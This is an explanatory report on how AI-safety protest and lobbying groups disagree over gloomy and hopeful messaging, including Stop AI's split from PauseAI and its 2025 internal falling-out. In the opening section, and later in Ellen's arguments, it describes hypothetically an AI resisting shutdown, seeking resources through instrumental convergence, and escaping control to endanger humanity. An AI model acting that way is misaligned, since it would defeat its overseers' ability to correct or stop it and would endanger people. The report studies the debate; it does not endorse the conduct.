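# Doom or hope: how AI-safety activists disagree over their message

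## The groups and the two kinds of message

Since 2023 a handful of activist groups have campaigned to stop or pause the building of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. They all believe that such AI poses an existential risk, in that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future, but they disagree about what to tell the public. In November 2025 a founder of Stop AI, a protest group in San Francisco, left the group after a dispute over the wording of its message. Its new leader, Matthew Hall, promised a more hopeful message, "rather than just trying to scare people, even if the truth is scary."

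A gloomy message opens with the likelihood of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, while a hopeful message opens with an achievable alternative future and what people can do to bring it about. Many campaigners instead open with harms that people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or harm to children. An everyday-harms message like this can be gloomy or hopeful in tone. Two people with the same view of the danger may choose different openings.

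### Why some people expect extinction

The argument begins with how engineers make AI. They train a very large network on data and test what comes out, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet reliably tell from the network which goals, if any, it has acquired. A system might therefore pursue goals that differ somewhat from what its developers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls money and computers, so systems with quite different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. A superintelligence with this tendency would have a reason to resist shutdown and, being more capable than the people trying to shut it down, a good chance of succeeding. It would not need to be hostile to do harm, just as humans have wiped out many less intelligent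 species without intending to.

In a press release, Stop AI (2025) argued that nobody should ever build a system smarter than all of humanity, because nobody can have experimental evidence that it will stay safe forever. Few technologies would meet that standard, but Stop AI answers that the developers bear the burden of proof because extinction is irreversible.

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, puts it at effectively zero. To find out why experts disagree, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be turned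 off by its owners if it misbehaves. People in the other see future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The camps overlap more than the extreme estimates suggest. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments. This may be because the arguments persuade people who encounter them, or equally because worried people seek them out. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. These percentages are rough, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and around ten of the respondents were safety researchers.

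### The groups

None of the protest groups is large. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) describes grassroots organisations as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, though Gates founded one and so is not a neutral judge.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, traces the name to an open letter published two months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has since become PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI wants to halt the building of more powerful AI until developers can show that it is safe, rather than ban it permanently. Its members hold demonstrations but may not break the law. Their first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and in May 2024 they protested in thirteen countries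 at once, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. In early 2026 the organisation listed leaders for thirteen countries, but having many chapters does not mean that its protests draw crowds. Its rally in Berlin in September 2026 was one of the first of its kind in Germany, and the headline of Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) was about why worry over AI brings so few people onto the streets.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation that belonged to that network until the two split in 2026. Its founder and director, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. The group demonstrates on Capitol Hill and lobbies members of Congress. It accepts anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI, and seeks support from both parties because its organisers saw climate change become a partisan issue in the United States. In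 Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Elmore explains the small size of the group's protests by saying that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, started Stop AI in 2024 to practise civil disobedience, which means openly but nonviolently breaking the law to press a demand. They wanted governments to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) permanently and to shut OpenAI down. AGI usually means AI that matches or beats people at most work, so the ban would apply well before AI reached superintelligence. Police arrested three members in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. That September Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, another leading AI company.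 *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes him arriving alone with a folding chair and a chalkboard that read "Hunger Strike Day 1". By April 2026 five people led the group jointly. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old organiser, began a 14-day jail sentence for her part in locking OpenAI's doors, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

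ControlAI, which grew out of the AI start-up Conjecture in 2023, holds no demonstrations. Its staff, who numbered fewer than 15 in the period to January 2026, brief lawmakers individually and ask for a global prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI (2026) reports that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and that more than 110 in the United Kingdom had backed its campaign. It also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, but the list seems to matter less than the meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* attributes only five to ten of the parliamentary supporters to the more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers. ControlAI also pays video creators to reach the wider public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000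 in 2025 and early 2026.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is much older. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, and for most of its history its staff did technical research on making advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, now want an international treaty that bans superintelligence. MIRI has no protest membership, and its leaders have reached the public mainly through their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

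### Four questions inside one dispute

Each group makes four choices about its message: how likely to say catastrophe is, whether to offer an achievable alternative, whether to lead with extinction or with everyday harms, and how harshly to speak of the people building AI. A group's answer to one does not determine its answers to the others, so sorting the groups into gloomy and hopeful ones conflates separate choices.

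The bluntest claim about the likelihood of disaster is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is also the slogan of a protest march: "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." On *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies page inviting people to Washington, the organisers insist that they do not mean this as hyperbole. PauseAI, by contrast, tells its volunteers in its *Communication Strategy* not to say that AI will take over, because nobody can predict the future, but to say "There is a significant chance that AI will go wrong soon". Messages within the network have varied. Elmore appeared in a 2024 documentary with a sign that read "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI."

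Slogans can also overstate the evidence cited for them. Stop AI announced a July 2025 protest with the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" and cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 19% chance of extinction. The typical answer is probably lower. In Field's summary of surveys by the same research group, AI Impacts, about 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, so most put it at 10% or lower.

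Whether to offer an alternative is a separate choice, because even a near-certain prediction of death can come with a way to avoid it. The march page follows its prediction immediately with "Don't build it". PauseAI gives the alternative more emphasis. It regularly says that "Superhuman AI is not inevitable" and points out that countries have already banned blinding laser weapons and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Wiblin (2026) takes the same approach in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, which offers seven projects for people who cannot work on AI full time and tells them, "That doesn't mean you're powerless." In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposes Firebell, a group organised around the alarm alone. Its members would endorse one statement, that AI poses a dire threat and that this is an emergency, and would then "make noise" and recruit more members. Grace expects a single simple statement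 to keep the message from drifting.

Of the groups, ControlAI focuses most on extinction and Pull The Plug, a British group, most on everyday harms. One video ControlAI paid for is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". In its account of its American work, ControlAI says it declines to support measures that leave the extinction risk untouched, such as moratoriums on data centers. Pull The Plug's *About Us* opens with AI's impact on "our industries, our communities, and our environment", and the group asks for citizens' assemblies with binding powers. PauseAI tries to combine the two messages. Its *Core Messaging and Talking Points* tells spokespeople "Don't lead with science fiction". They should begin with AI that writes emails or replaces customer service staff, and then say that far more powerful systems are on the way.

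Some AI activists want to copy climate campaigners, who made a global danger tangible by tying it to nearby harms such as traffic pollution. Others doubt that this would work for AI. Transformer reported that the writer Anton Leicht expects a broad movement to end up with reductive slogans and misguided proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, told the same outlet that people worried about the water that data centers use and people worried about superintelligence have trouble agreeing even on the facts.

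Stop AI has been the harshest group toward the people who build AI. Its 2025 press release included the sentence "OpenAI is knowingly risking everyone's lives", and one of its protesters climbed on stage at a conference to call the chair of the trust that helps govern Anthropic a murderer. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the European Union, attacks the builders' greed: "They rake in billions, we live with the consequences." A milder approach is to cite what the builders themselves say. PauseAI's spokespeople learn to say that "the people building these systems say they expect to succeed" within a few years. Most groups combine the two approaches awkwardly. Stop AI's press release quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as an authority on the danger and a few paragraphs later accuses his company of knowingly risking everyone's lives.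 Kaufmyn addressed the executives as people who might still change their minds, urging them to "regain your humanity", the phrase that gave IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) its title.

### The case for each kind of message

Activists who favor frank warnings appeal to honesty and urgency. Someone who believes everyone may die but talks only about jobs misleads listeners about why they are campaigning. PauseAI forbids "tactical self-censorship" because if every group softened its views to protect its credibility, nobody would be left to speak the truth. ControlAI argues that stopping superintelligence would require great sacrifices from countries, and that governments will not make them for a danger they barely understand.

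In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) responds to people who say he is dodging a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. He cites early readers' praise for the book, which was warmer than he had expected. Praise before publication is weak evidence of how the general public will react, and Soares himself asks how filtered it is. ControlAI has a better record, since about half of the British lawmakers it briefs "without mincing words" go on to support its campaign. But no comparable group of lawmakers heard a softer version, so the support may be due to the bluntness or simply to the meeting.

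The opposing worry is that fear without a way out leaves people doing nothing. PauseAI insists on candour, but it warns its volunteers that listeners' gut reaction to such an extreme scenario is to dismiss it as crazy talk. Those who do believe it feel dread, which stops them from acting. PauseAI argues that fatalism is even comfortable, because a person without hope has no duty to work for a good outcome. This argument concerns efficacy, a person's belief that an action would work and that they can take it, which researchers have long studied in health campaigns. Wiblin's reading of opinion polls gives the argument some support. He writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. If he is right, most people hardly need convincing that there is a danger. That does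 not settle which message to use, because a list of useful things to do might lead mildly worried people to act, but a blunt warning might worry them more.

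## How Stop AI split from PauseAI in 2024

On 12 February 2024 dozens of people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The organisers were Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Sam Kirchner, a former electrical technician who campaigned under the name No AGI. OpenAI had just dropped its ban on military uses of its models, and both organisers wanted it to refuse the Pentagon as a client. But their larger aims differed. In VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, Elmore called for a worldwide pause on the most advanced AI "until it's safe", while Kirchner said that nobody should build AGI at all.

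Kirchner met Guido Reichstadter through PauseAI. Reichstadter had worked as a jeweller for 20 years and had a long record of protest. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks over climate change outside a Florida mayor's office, then spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge after the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion. According to Morgan, the two bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow, and that led to Stop AI. City Journal, a magazine hostile to the group, dates Stop AI's first regular protests to April 2024, two months after the joint protest.

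PauseAI US gives the same reason for the break. In a November 2025 statement, which circulated with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, it said Stop AI exists because PauseAI's leaders would not let the two men take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." But PauseAI added a note that same November to its page about the February protest, saying that Kirchner "has never been a member, volunteer, or leader within PauseAI". Perhaps Elmore meant that she had shut the two men out of events rather than ended a formal membership.

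All these accounts date from after Kirchner had left Stop AI and after OpenAI had locked down its offices over threats that callers to the police attributed to him. By then PauseAI had good reason to stress its distance from him and its respect for the law. Neither side seems to have published an account at the time of the break. But Reichstadter had no motive to flatter PauseAI, so his agreement about the reason for the split makes that explanation somewhat more credible.

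### PauseAI's rules on protest

PauseAI asks everyone at its demonstrations to accept a code of conduct with eight commitments, including to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law and follow police instructions. PauseAI US also makes its volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and within the law. Its organisers consult the authorities and the building's security staff, and assign one volunteer to keep the pavement clear. PauseAI seems to have taken this position before the split, since The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from around the time of the joint protest, has a part headed "Pause AI Doesn't Advocate For Disruptions Or Violence".

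The rules also cover what protesters say. PauseAI US checks signs and rejects any with words or images, such as blood, that might suggest violence, even unintentionally. In the code's last commitment, "Action over doom", protesters promise to focus on workable solutions and so create a "more empowering and hopeful atmosphere". At one Stop AI protest, according to City Journal, someone dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. PauseAI US would probably not have allowed that, even if it was lawful. But the code is undated, so the promise about hope may have been added after the split.

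### Blockades and interruptions

Stop AI based its plan partly on research into protest movements. Its *Proposal* cites a study which found that movements very often bring down a tyrannical government once 3.5% of the population actively joins peaceful protests. The study was about overthrowing governments, not changing technology policy, but Stop AI applies it to its own campaign by calling the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about twelve million people. Stop AI had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to figures from The Register cited in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

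The group also had a plan that needed far fewer people. In an October 2024 press release, it said that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centers. Its organiser Remmelt Ellen made a more modest case in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), which describes a blockade as a way to make trouble for OpenAI and get attention. Many other communities would then have to restrict the data, labour and hardware that AI companies need.

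The activists planned to block OpenAI's gate and go back after each arrest until a judge kept them in jail to await trial. At trial they would plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. If they won, they hoped to be free to block AI offices as often as they liked.

Techdirt's article, by a long-standing critic of the movement, lists a road blockade outside OpenAI on 12 September 2024 and blockades of its entrance on 24 September and 21 October. Before its February 2025 protest, Stop AI said that at least six people would risk arrest, according to FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Police had to cut the chains off the doors, and the protest ended in three arrests. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman with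 a subpoena, which Stop AI hoped would let a jury question him about extinction.

KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that Reichstadter went back to OpenAI in December 2025 and that police arrested him for apparently violating a court order to stay away. By Morgan's account, he had already left Stop AI in August. The blockades got news coverage, but there is no sign they slowed OpenAI. Wynd Kaufmyn's jail sentence in 2026 suggests the courts did not give the group the freedom it had hoped for.

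Stop AI also targeted people who shared many of its fears. The protester who called the chair of Anthropic's trust a murderer also insulted the audience at the event, Effective Altruism Global, a conference for a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety. Two months later, according to Transformer, a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns about its dangers. On social media Stop AI criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky and called Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI-safety forum LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer". Elmore and Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, came out of effective altruism, although Elmore has become more critical of it. Émile Torres, one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters, has called the movement "sort of a cult".

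### Doubt and certainty

In an October 2024 press release, Stop AI put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. Its reason, which it repeated in its 2025 release, was that nobody can prove such a system safe. The lack of proof is a reason for caution, but it does not make extinction nearly certain.

Ellen admitted that this was "a reasoning leap" and offered a different argument. An AGI that could maintain itself would keep changing, and no control system could foresee all the effects of those changes. Its hardware would also benefit from conditions that kill people, such as extreme temperatures. Ellen argued that even a small risk of lethal failure adds up to near certainty over a long enough time.

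In the comments on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, one reader replied that failures in automated factories do not build up until everyone there dies, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. Ellen answered that factories depend on human workers and suppliers, so they cannot harm too many of them and keep running, but that an AGI that did every job in its own supply chain would not have that limit. Another reader suggested dividing control among several independent AIs, so that the others could stop one that went wrong. Ellen doubted that they could catch enough of the possible failures, and the two never agreed.

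Ellen's argument is about the long run and failures that build up "at some unknown rate", so even if it is right, it cannot support the aim City Journal found on Stop AI's website, "to prevent human extinction in 1-3 years". Ellen also wrote that the idea of AGI within a year "makes no sense", so the group's organisers disagreed about how urgent the danger was.

Ellen's post did badly among people who already worried about AI. A copy from the effective altruism forum shows a score of –13. One sympathetic reader wished Stop AI would drop the 99% figure, because even its natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say they disagreed with it. Another warned that readers would notice only that figure and dismiss the group as cranks. Ellen broadly accepted the criticism of the writing but stood by the conclusion.

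PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, says that its official channels should not claim certain death. When about a dozen people called for a pause outside OpenAI in May 2024, KQED recorded signs that read "When in doubt, pause" and "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." Stop AI's slogans included "AI Will Kill Us All" and "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!" Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can agree with the May 2024 signs but not with these Stop AI slogans.

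Individuals did not always keep to their group's line. Elmore's sign in the 2024 documentary was about as bleak as anything from Stop AI. Kirchner's wording could be more careful than that of his group's banners. He told Campbell (2025), in *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence*, that extinction was very likely "if we lose control of it".

### What each group could promise

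PauseAI can tell people that they will get the benefits of advanced AI once it is safe. This message suits its members, most of whom consider themselves "techno-optimists", according to the group's FAQ. Some members objected when Transformer described the group as anti-AI.

Stop AI cannot make that promise, because it believes that "AI safety is an illusion". Its *Proposal*, which it wrote or updated after the split, rejects even a cure for cancer or a fix for climate change as a reason to build AGI. Stop AI wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It also wants them to set up an agency whose members must believe that controlling AGI is impossible, so even a breakthrough in safety research would probably not end the ban.

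The *Proposal* would also limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all modern AI. The limit would start at 10<sup>25</sup>, roughly the number used to train GPT-4, and eventually fall to 10<sup>12</sup>. Stop AI compares the lower figure to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but that confuses a computer's speed with the total number of operations it performs. An ordinary laptop can do 10<sup>12</sup> operations in a few seconds. Taken literally, the limit would outlaw almost every neural network now in use, including many that have nothing to do with AGI. Stop AI first suggested phasing these systems out slowly to keep infrastructure from collapsing, but then argued that a swift limit would be better, because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

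Stop AI therefore offered a good future that was mostly the present without AI companies. People would keep jobs that give them a purpose, and human thought would "remain at the forefront of intelligence". At the joint protest, Kirchner had suggested something more ambitious, whole brain emulation, or running a working copy of a human brain on a computer, but the *Proposal* does not take up the idea.

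Stop AI was much more hopeful about protest than about technology. Despite its gloomy slogans, it told volunteers in one document that if they reached 3.5% of the population "we can stop AI development". In the same document, it conceded that civil disobedience might not work, but thought it worth trying "if we are all going to die".

### Who joined Stop AI

An activist on Stop AI's Discord server says that many members joined because of jobs, the environment or creative rights, although the group put extinction first. Kaufmyn, for example, met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a pro-Palestine protest and started going to meetings. She told Morgan that the problem with AI comes from "corporations running the world", and that for her the campaign is about being anti-establishment and anti-fascist. Matthew Hall, who later became the group's leader, talks about the campaign in religious terms. In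 KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026), he prays for Pope Leo to guide humanity to victory over artificial superintelligence.

People with such different motives had some reason to prefer Stop AI's demand to PauseAI's. Even a safe AGI could take an illustrator's work or a driver's job, so a permanent ban would protect them better than a pause that ends once AI is safe. The *Proposal* also demands that members of a profession be able to vote to ban AI tools that threaten their jobs, and that governments outlaw all AI-generated images, video, audio and text. Kirchner shared some of these worries. In a press release that WIRED quotes, he said he would find "life not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs.

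The plan to plead necessity gave the group another reason to talk about everyday harms. Ellen wrote that Kirchner and others would testify about imminent harms, "not just extinction risk", and that their defence was based on the harm OpenAI was already doing. But in the press release these harms came after the 99% figure. One reader was glad they were included but thought that by then "everyone will have written you off".

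### Tactics or message

The split was probably over tactics. PauseAI US and Reichstadter both say so, and nobody involved has named the slogans as the reason. In February 2024 PauseAI's message was, if anything, the gloomier of the two. Its page for the joint protest began with scientists' warnings about the end of humanity. The same page credited Kirchner with warning of a "Psychological Threat", the loss of meaning when machines do everyone's work, which would apply "even if AGI doesn't kill us". Kirchner later told an interviewer that extinction was "our primary concern". The founders may already have wanted harsher slogans when they left, since City Journal reports that such slogans were in use by April, but nobody has produced a document from those two months that would settle the question.

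The organisers' answers to VentureBeat show that their demands already differed before the split, but this had not stopped them from working together. After the split, Stop AI's tactics and message began to support each other. Breaking the law is easier to justify to someone who expects to die soon, and Kirchner said that a criminal record "doesn't matter" if everyone is going to be dead. Blockades also do not need majority approval. A commenter on Ellen's post summarised the view of Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, that disruptive protest works by attracting a committed minority, even if most people dislike it. Reichstadter told Morgan something similar about the campaign against AI: "This is not necessarily about reaching everybody." PauseAI US lobbies members of both parties in Congress, so it can risk putting off far fewer people.

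Civil disobedience does not require a gloomy message. In early 2026 Kaufmyn still wanted people to resist the AI companies by breaking the law, but she told Morgan that the group did not want its message "to be all doom".

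## The falling-out inside Stop AI in November 2025

By the time Kaufmyn said this, Stop AI had lost both of the founders who broke with PauseAI. Guido Reichstadter left first. A Stop AI press release of 24 July 2025 still listed him as a co-founder, alongside Sam Kirchner and Derek Allen. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left in August "amid internal disputes", but does not say what they were about. Stop AI later gave a different account. Goldman reports that in April 2026 the group wrote on X that it had removed both Reichstadter and Kirchner in 2025. Both accounts may be partly true, since people sometimes leave a group just before it expels them. But Stop AI posted this within days of an attack on Sam Altman's home, when it had good reason to stress its distance from its more confrontational founders.

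Reichstadter never broke completely with the group. He had already left when he began his hunger strike outside Anthropic on 1 September, but *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) counts the strike among the group's actions. On 21 November he stood outside the San Francisco courthouse with Wynd Kaufmyn, his co-defendant in the case over the OpenAI blockades. Nobody seems to have tied his exit to the group's message. His own language stayed gloomy, since KQED quotes him accusing the AI companies of leading humanity in a "suicide race".

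Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, joined as Reichstadter's time in the group was ending. He had quit his job and was living on the street when a priest advised him to look for a community. In June 2025 he moved into a house with Stop AI's three core members, none of whom had a day job. He feared superintelligence as much as they did, and compared humans to ants that a more powerful species would wipe out if they became a nuisance. In October he told KALW that the housemates argued and fought, partly from stress and partly because they agreed on little besides their goal. The group elected him leader on 28 October.

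### The week of 16 November

The fullest account of what followed appeared in The Atlantic in December 2025 and relies mainly on Hall and Kaufmyn. On Sunday 16 November, they said, the group met to plan a demonstration, and Kirchner disagreed with the others about the wording of its message. He grew so upset that the meeting broke down, and he left saying he would pursue his idea alone.

That evening, Hall alleges, Kirchner confronted him and demanded access to the group's funds. Hall refused because Kirchner's manner made him worry about what the money was for. Kirchner then punched him several times in the head, according to Hall. The next morning, Hall says, Kirchner was apologetic but exasperated, and told him "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members of the group called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what Kirchner might do, but nothing came of the call.

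The group dealt with the matter privately for the next few days. In a statement on 22 November, which circulated with WIRED's report, Stop AI said that Kirchner had accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. It also said that it had expelled him and that its members had last had contact with him on the evening of 20 November.

Just before four on Friday morning, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Techdirt found an invitation that named him as a speaker at a press conference on the courthouse steps four hours later. He missed that day's hearing in the blockade case, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest for failing to appear, not for the alleged assault. Members of the group went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. He had left his phone and laptop on the bed, but his bicycle and camping gear were gone.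 They contacted the police again and warned the security staff of the major AI companies.

Shortly before 11 that morning, the police received an emergency call about a man threatening to hurt people near OpenAI's offices. Callers told the police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". On a recording of police radio, someone says the man may have bought weapons. OpenAI told its staff to stay inside, and to take off their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left. An internal message said the man "has expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees".

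Stop AI, however, said the next day that it knew of no specific threat and had not believed that Kirchner owned a weapon. Morgan traces the lockdown to a Stop AI member who called the police, as a precaution, to say that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies. If Morgan is right, the lockdown is not independent evidence that Kirchner threatened anyone. A senior member of OpenAI's security team also told staff that day that there was "no indication of active threat activity". Even so, in early December the police were still warning that Kirchner could be armed and dangerous.

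### What Kirchner's side might be

Nearly everything known about the quarrel comes from one side. Kirchner did not immediately reply to WIRED, and The Atlantic could not reach him. Hall is both the alleged victim and the leader whose approach Kirchner opposed. Kaufmyn supports Hall's account of the meeting but was not present at the alleged assault. She went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for a concussion, and he showed The Atlantic his discharge form. The form makes it more likely that he was hurt that evening, but it cannot show who hurt him or why. No court has tested the allegations of assault or threats.

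The closest thing to Kirchner's side of the dispute is what he said before he disappeared. In the invitation to the press conference, he said that letting OpenAI develop superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of people he loved and everyone else on Earth. At an earlier protest outside OpenAI that KALW recorded, he said that anyone found guilty of trying to build it should stand trial for "the attempted murder of everybody on Earth". Protesters around him were dressed as robots and grim reapers, with "Stop AI" written on their scythes in dripping blood.

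These statements show the kind of message he favoured, but not what he wanted to say at the group's planned demonstration. Neither his proposed wording nor the others' seems to be public. They may have disagreed about the whole purpose of the protest or about a single line on a banner.

### Five possible causes

Stop AI's first explanation, a statement on 22 November, did not mention the disagreement over its message. The group blamed Kirchner for assaulting a member who would not give him access to funds, and for renouncing nonviolence. The argument over wording became public in The Atlantic about two weeks later. The group may have omitted it simply because slogans would have been out of place in a warning about a missing and possibly dangerous man. But Hall was presenting a new message when he brought up the disagreement about the old one, so he had some interest in making the message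 seem important.

He told The Atlantic that one cause of the falling-out was that he and other members did not fully support the gloomy message Kirchner favoured. "I think that made him feel betrayed and scared," he said. Sorgen, another activist, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons as a young woman, said she had sometimes talked to Kirchner about toning down his message because Stop AI would need mass support, which suggests the disagreement was an old one.

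Hall also cited impatience, saying that Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress. Much of the time allowed by Stop AI's own deadline of one to three years had passed, and the trial that was supposed to put the danger of extinction before a jury kept being delayed. The hearing on 21 November ended with a new date of 5 December, and the court later moved the trial to the end of January.

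Losing faith in nonviolence concerns what activists do, not how gloomy their public message is. The two could be connected, since someone who expects everyone to die soon may decide that any means are acceptable. But Kaufmyn and Reichstadter held much the same beliefs and remained committed to nonviolence. On the day Kirchner disappeared, Kaufmyn said there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". Reichstadter said he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes". Belief in an imminent catastrophe therefore cannot by itself explain why Kirchner, if Hall's account is right, gave up on nonviolence and they did not. *You can't trust violence*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, calls the episode surprising because Stop AI had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the beginning.

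The demand for money may have grown out of the argument about wording. Kirchner had just said he would go ahead alone, and he may have wanted the funds for his own version of the demonstration. After the alleged assault, Hall feared that Kirchner might get a weapon. There is no public evidence of what Kirchner meant to buy.

The participants have said least about leadership as a cause, although the timing suggests it played a part. The meeting took place 19 days after the election. Kirchner, who had founded the group, asked Hall, who had joined that summer, for access to its funds. Hall's refusal would have made it clear that Kirchner was no longer in charge. But nobody has said publicly that Kirchner resented the election, or whether he wanted the position.

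The disagreement over the message probably explains how the quarrel began better than how it ended. The members had lived and worked together for months while disagreeing about a great deal, and by Hall and Kaufmyn's account, a disagreement over wording broke up the meeting. But Stop AI gave the alleged assault, not the disagreement, as its reason for expelling Kirchner. Without the alleged assault, he might have run his own protests and stayed a member, or left and founded another group, as he had after working with PauseAI US.

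### A general strike instead of a warning

Hall told The Atlantic that Stop AI would now emphasise that a different future was still possible. He told The Daily Californian, a student newspaper in Berkeley, that he felt "a moral obligation to warn people", but that when people get too scared "they just kind of shut down". PauseAI gives its volunteers almost the same reason for avoiding despair. Hall seems to have drawn his view from the people around him, since he told KALW even before the break that some members were losing hope and that he was trying to keep them motivated.

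One of his ideas was to help organise a global general strike, in which workers in many industries and countries would stop work at the same time. He wanted it to happen before AI took over too many jobs, because a strike has little force if employers don't need the strikers.

A slogan such as "AI Will Kill Us All" leaves listeners with a fear and no obvious way to act on it. A call to strike offers efficacy because it gives them a specific action that most employees are physically able to take and an explanation of how it would work. Companies lose money when their staff stay at home, and governments come under pressure to settle. A strike also has a deadline that people can watch approaching in their own workplaces, whereas they have to take the date of extinction on trust.

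The old blockades gave people something to do, but few can risk repeated arrest, and only a small core of the group ever did. Each person would have to do less in a strike, but it would need far more people. Someone deciding whether to join might not find it promising, because a worker who walks out alone loses a day's pay, and perhaps the job, without achieving anything. A group with a handful of full-time members could hardly reassure that worker that millions of others would walk out too.

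Some scholars also see labour as the force most likely to win a ban. A paper co-written by Peder Skjelbred on how to secure a lasting ban on advanced AI discusses an earlier proposal to use AI accidents as warning shots that would turn the public against the technology. The paper finds serious ethical and practical problems with this proposal. It suggests drawing instead on the social unrest that rapid automation would cause, arguing that widespread job losses could mobilise labour movements around the world.

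This supports Hall's idea but also raises a timing problem. A strike held before job losses may attract too few workers if those losses are what persuade people to join. But waiting may leave strikers with too little leverage, if Hall is right that workers lose it as AI replaces them. The best time would be when many people have seen colleagues lose their jobs but most still have their own. Call-centre workers and nurses might reach that point years apart, which would make a single global strike hard to time.

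Hall's own optimism came from his faith rather than a plan. He told KALW that he never loses hope because he firmly believes "God wants us to succeed". That belief may have kept him going through a difficult autumn, but it gives people who do not share his faith no reason to hope. They would need to hear about a plan, such as the strike, and why it could work.

### How much the message changed

The first hopeful words Stop AI published after the break came in its statement of 22 November, which ended with an appeal to Kirchner to let the group know he was safe, followed by "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." In an online discussion of WIRED's report, one reader called this "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people were afraid that Kirchner might hurt them.

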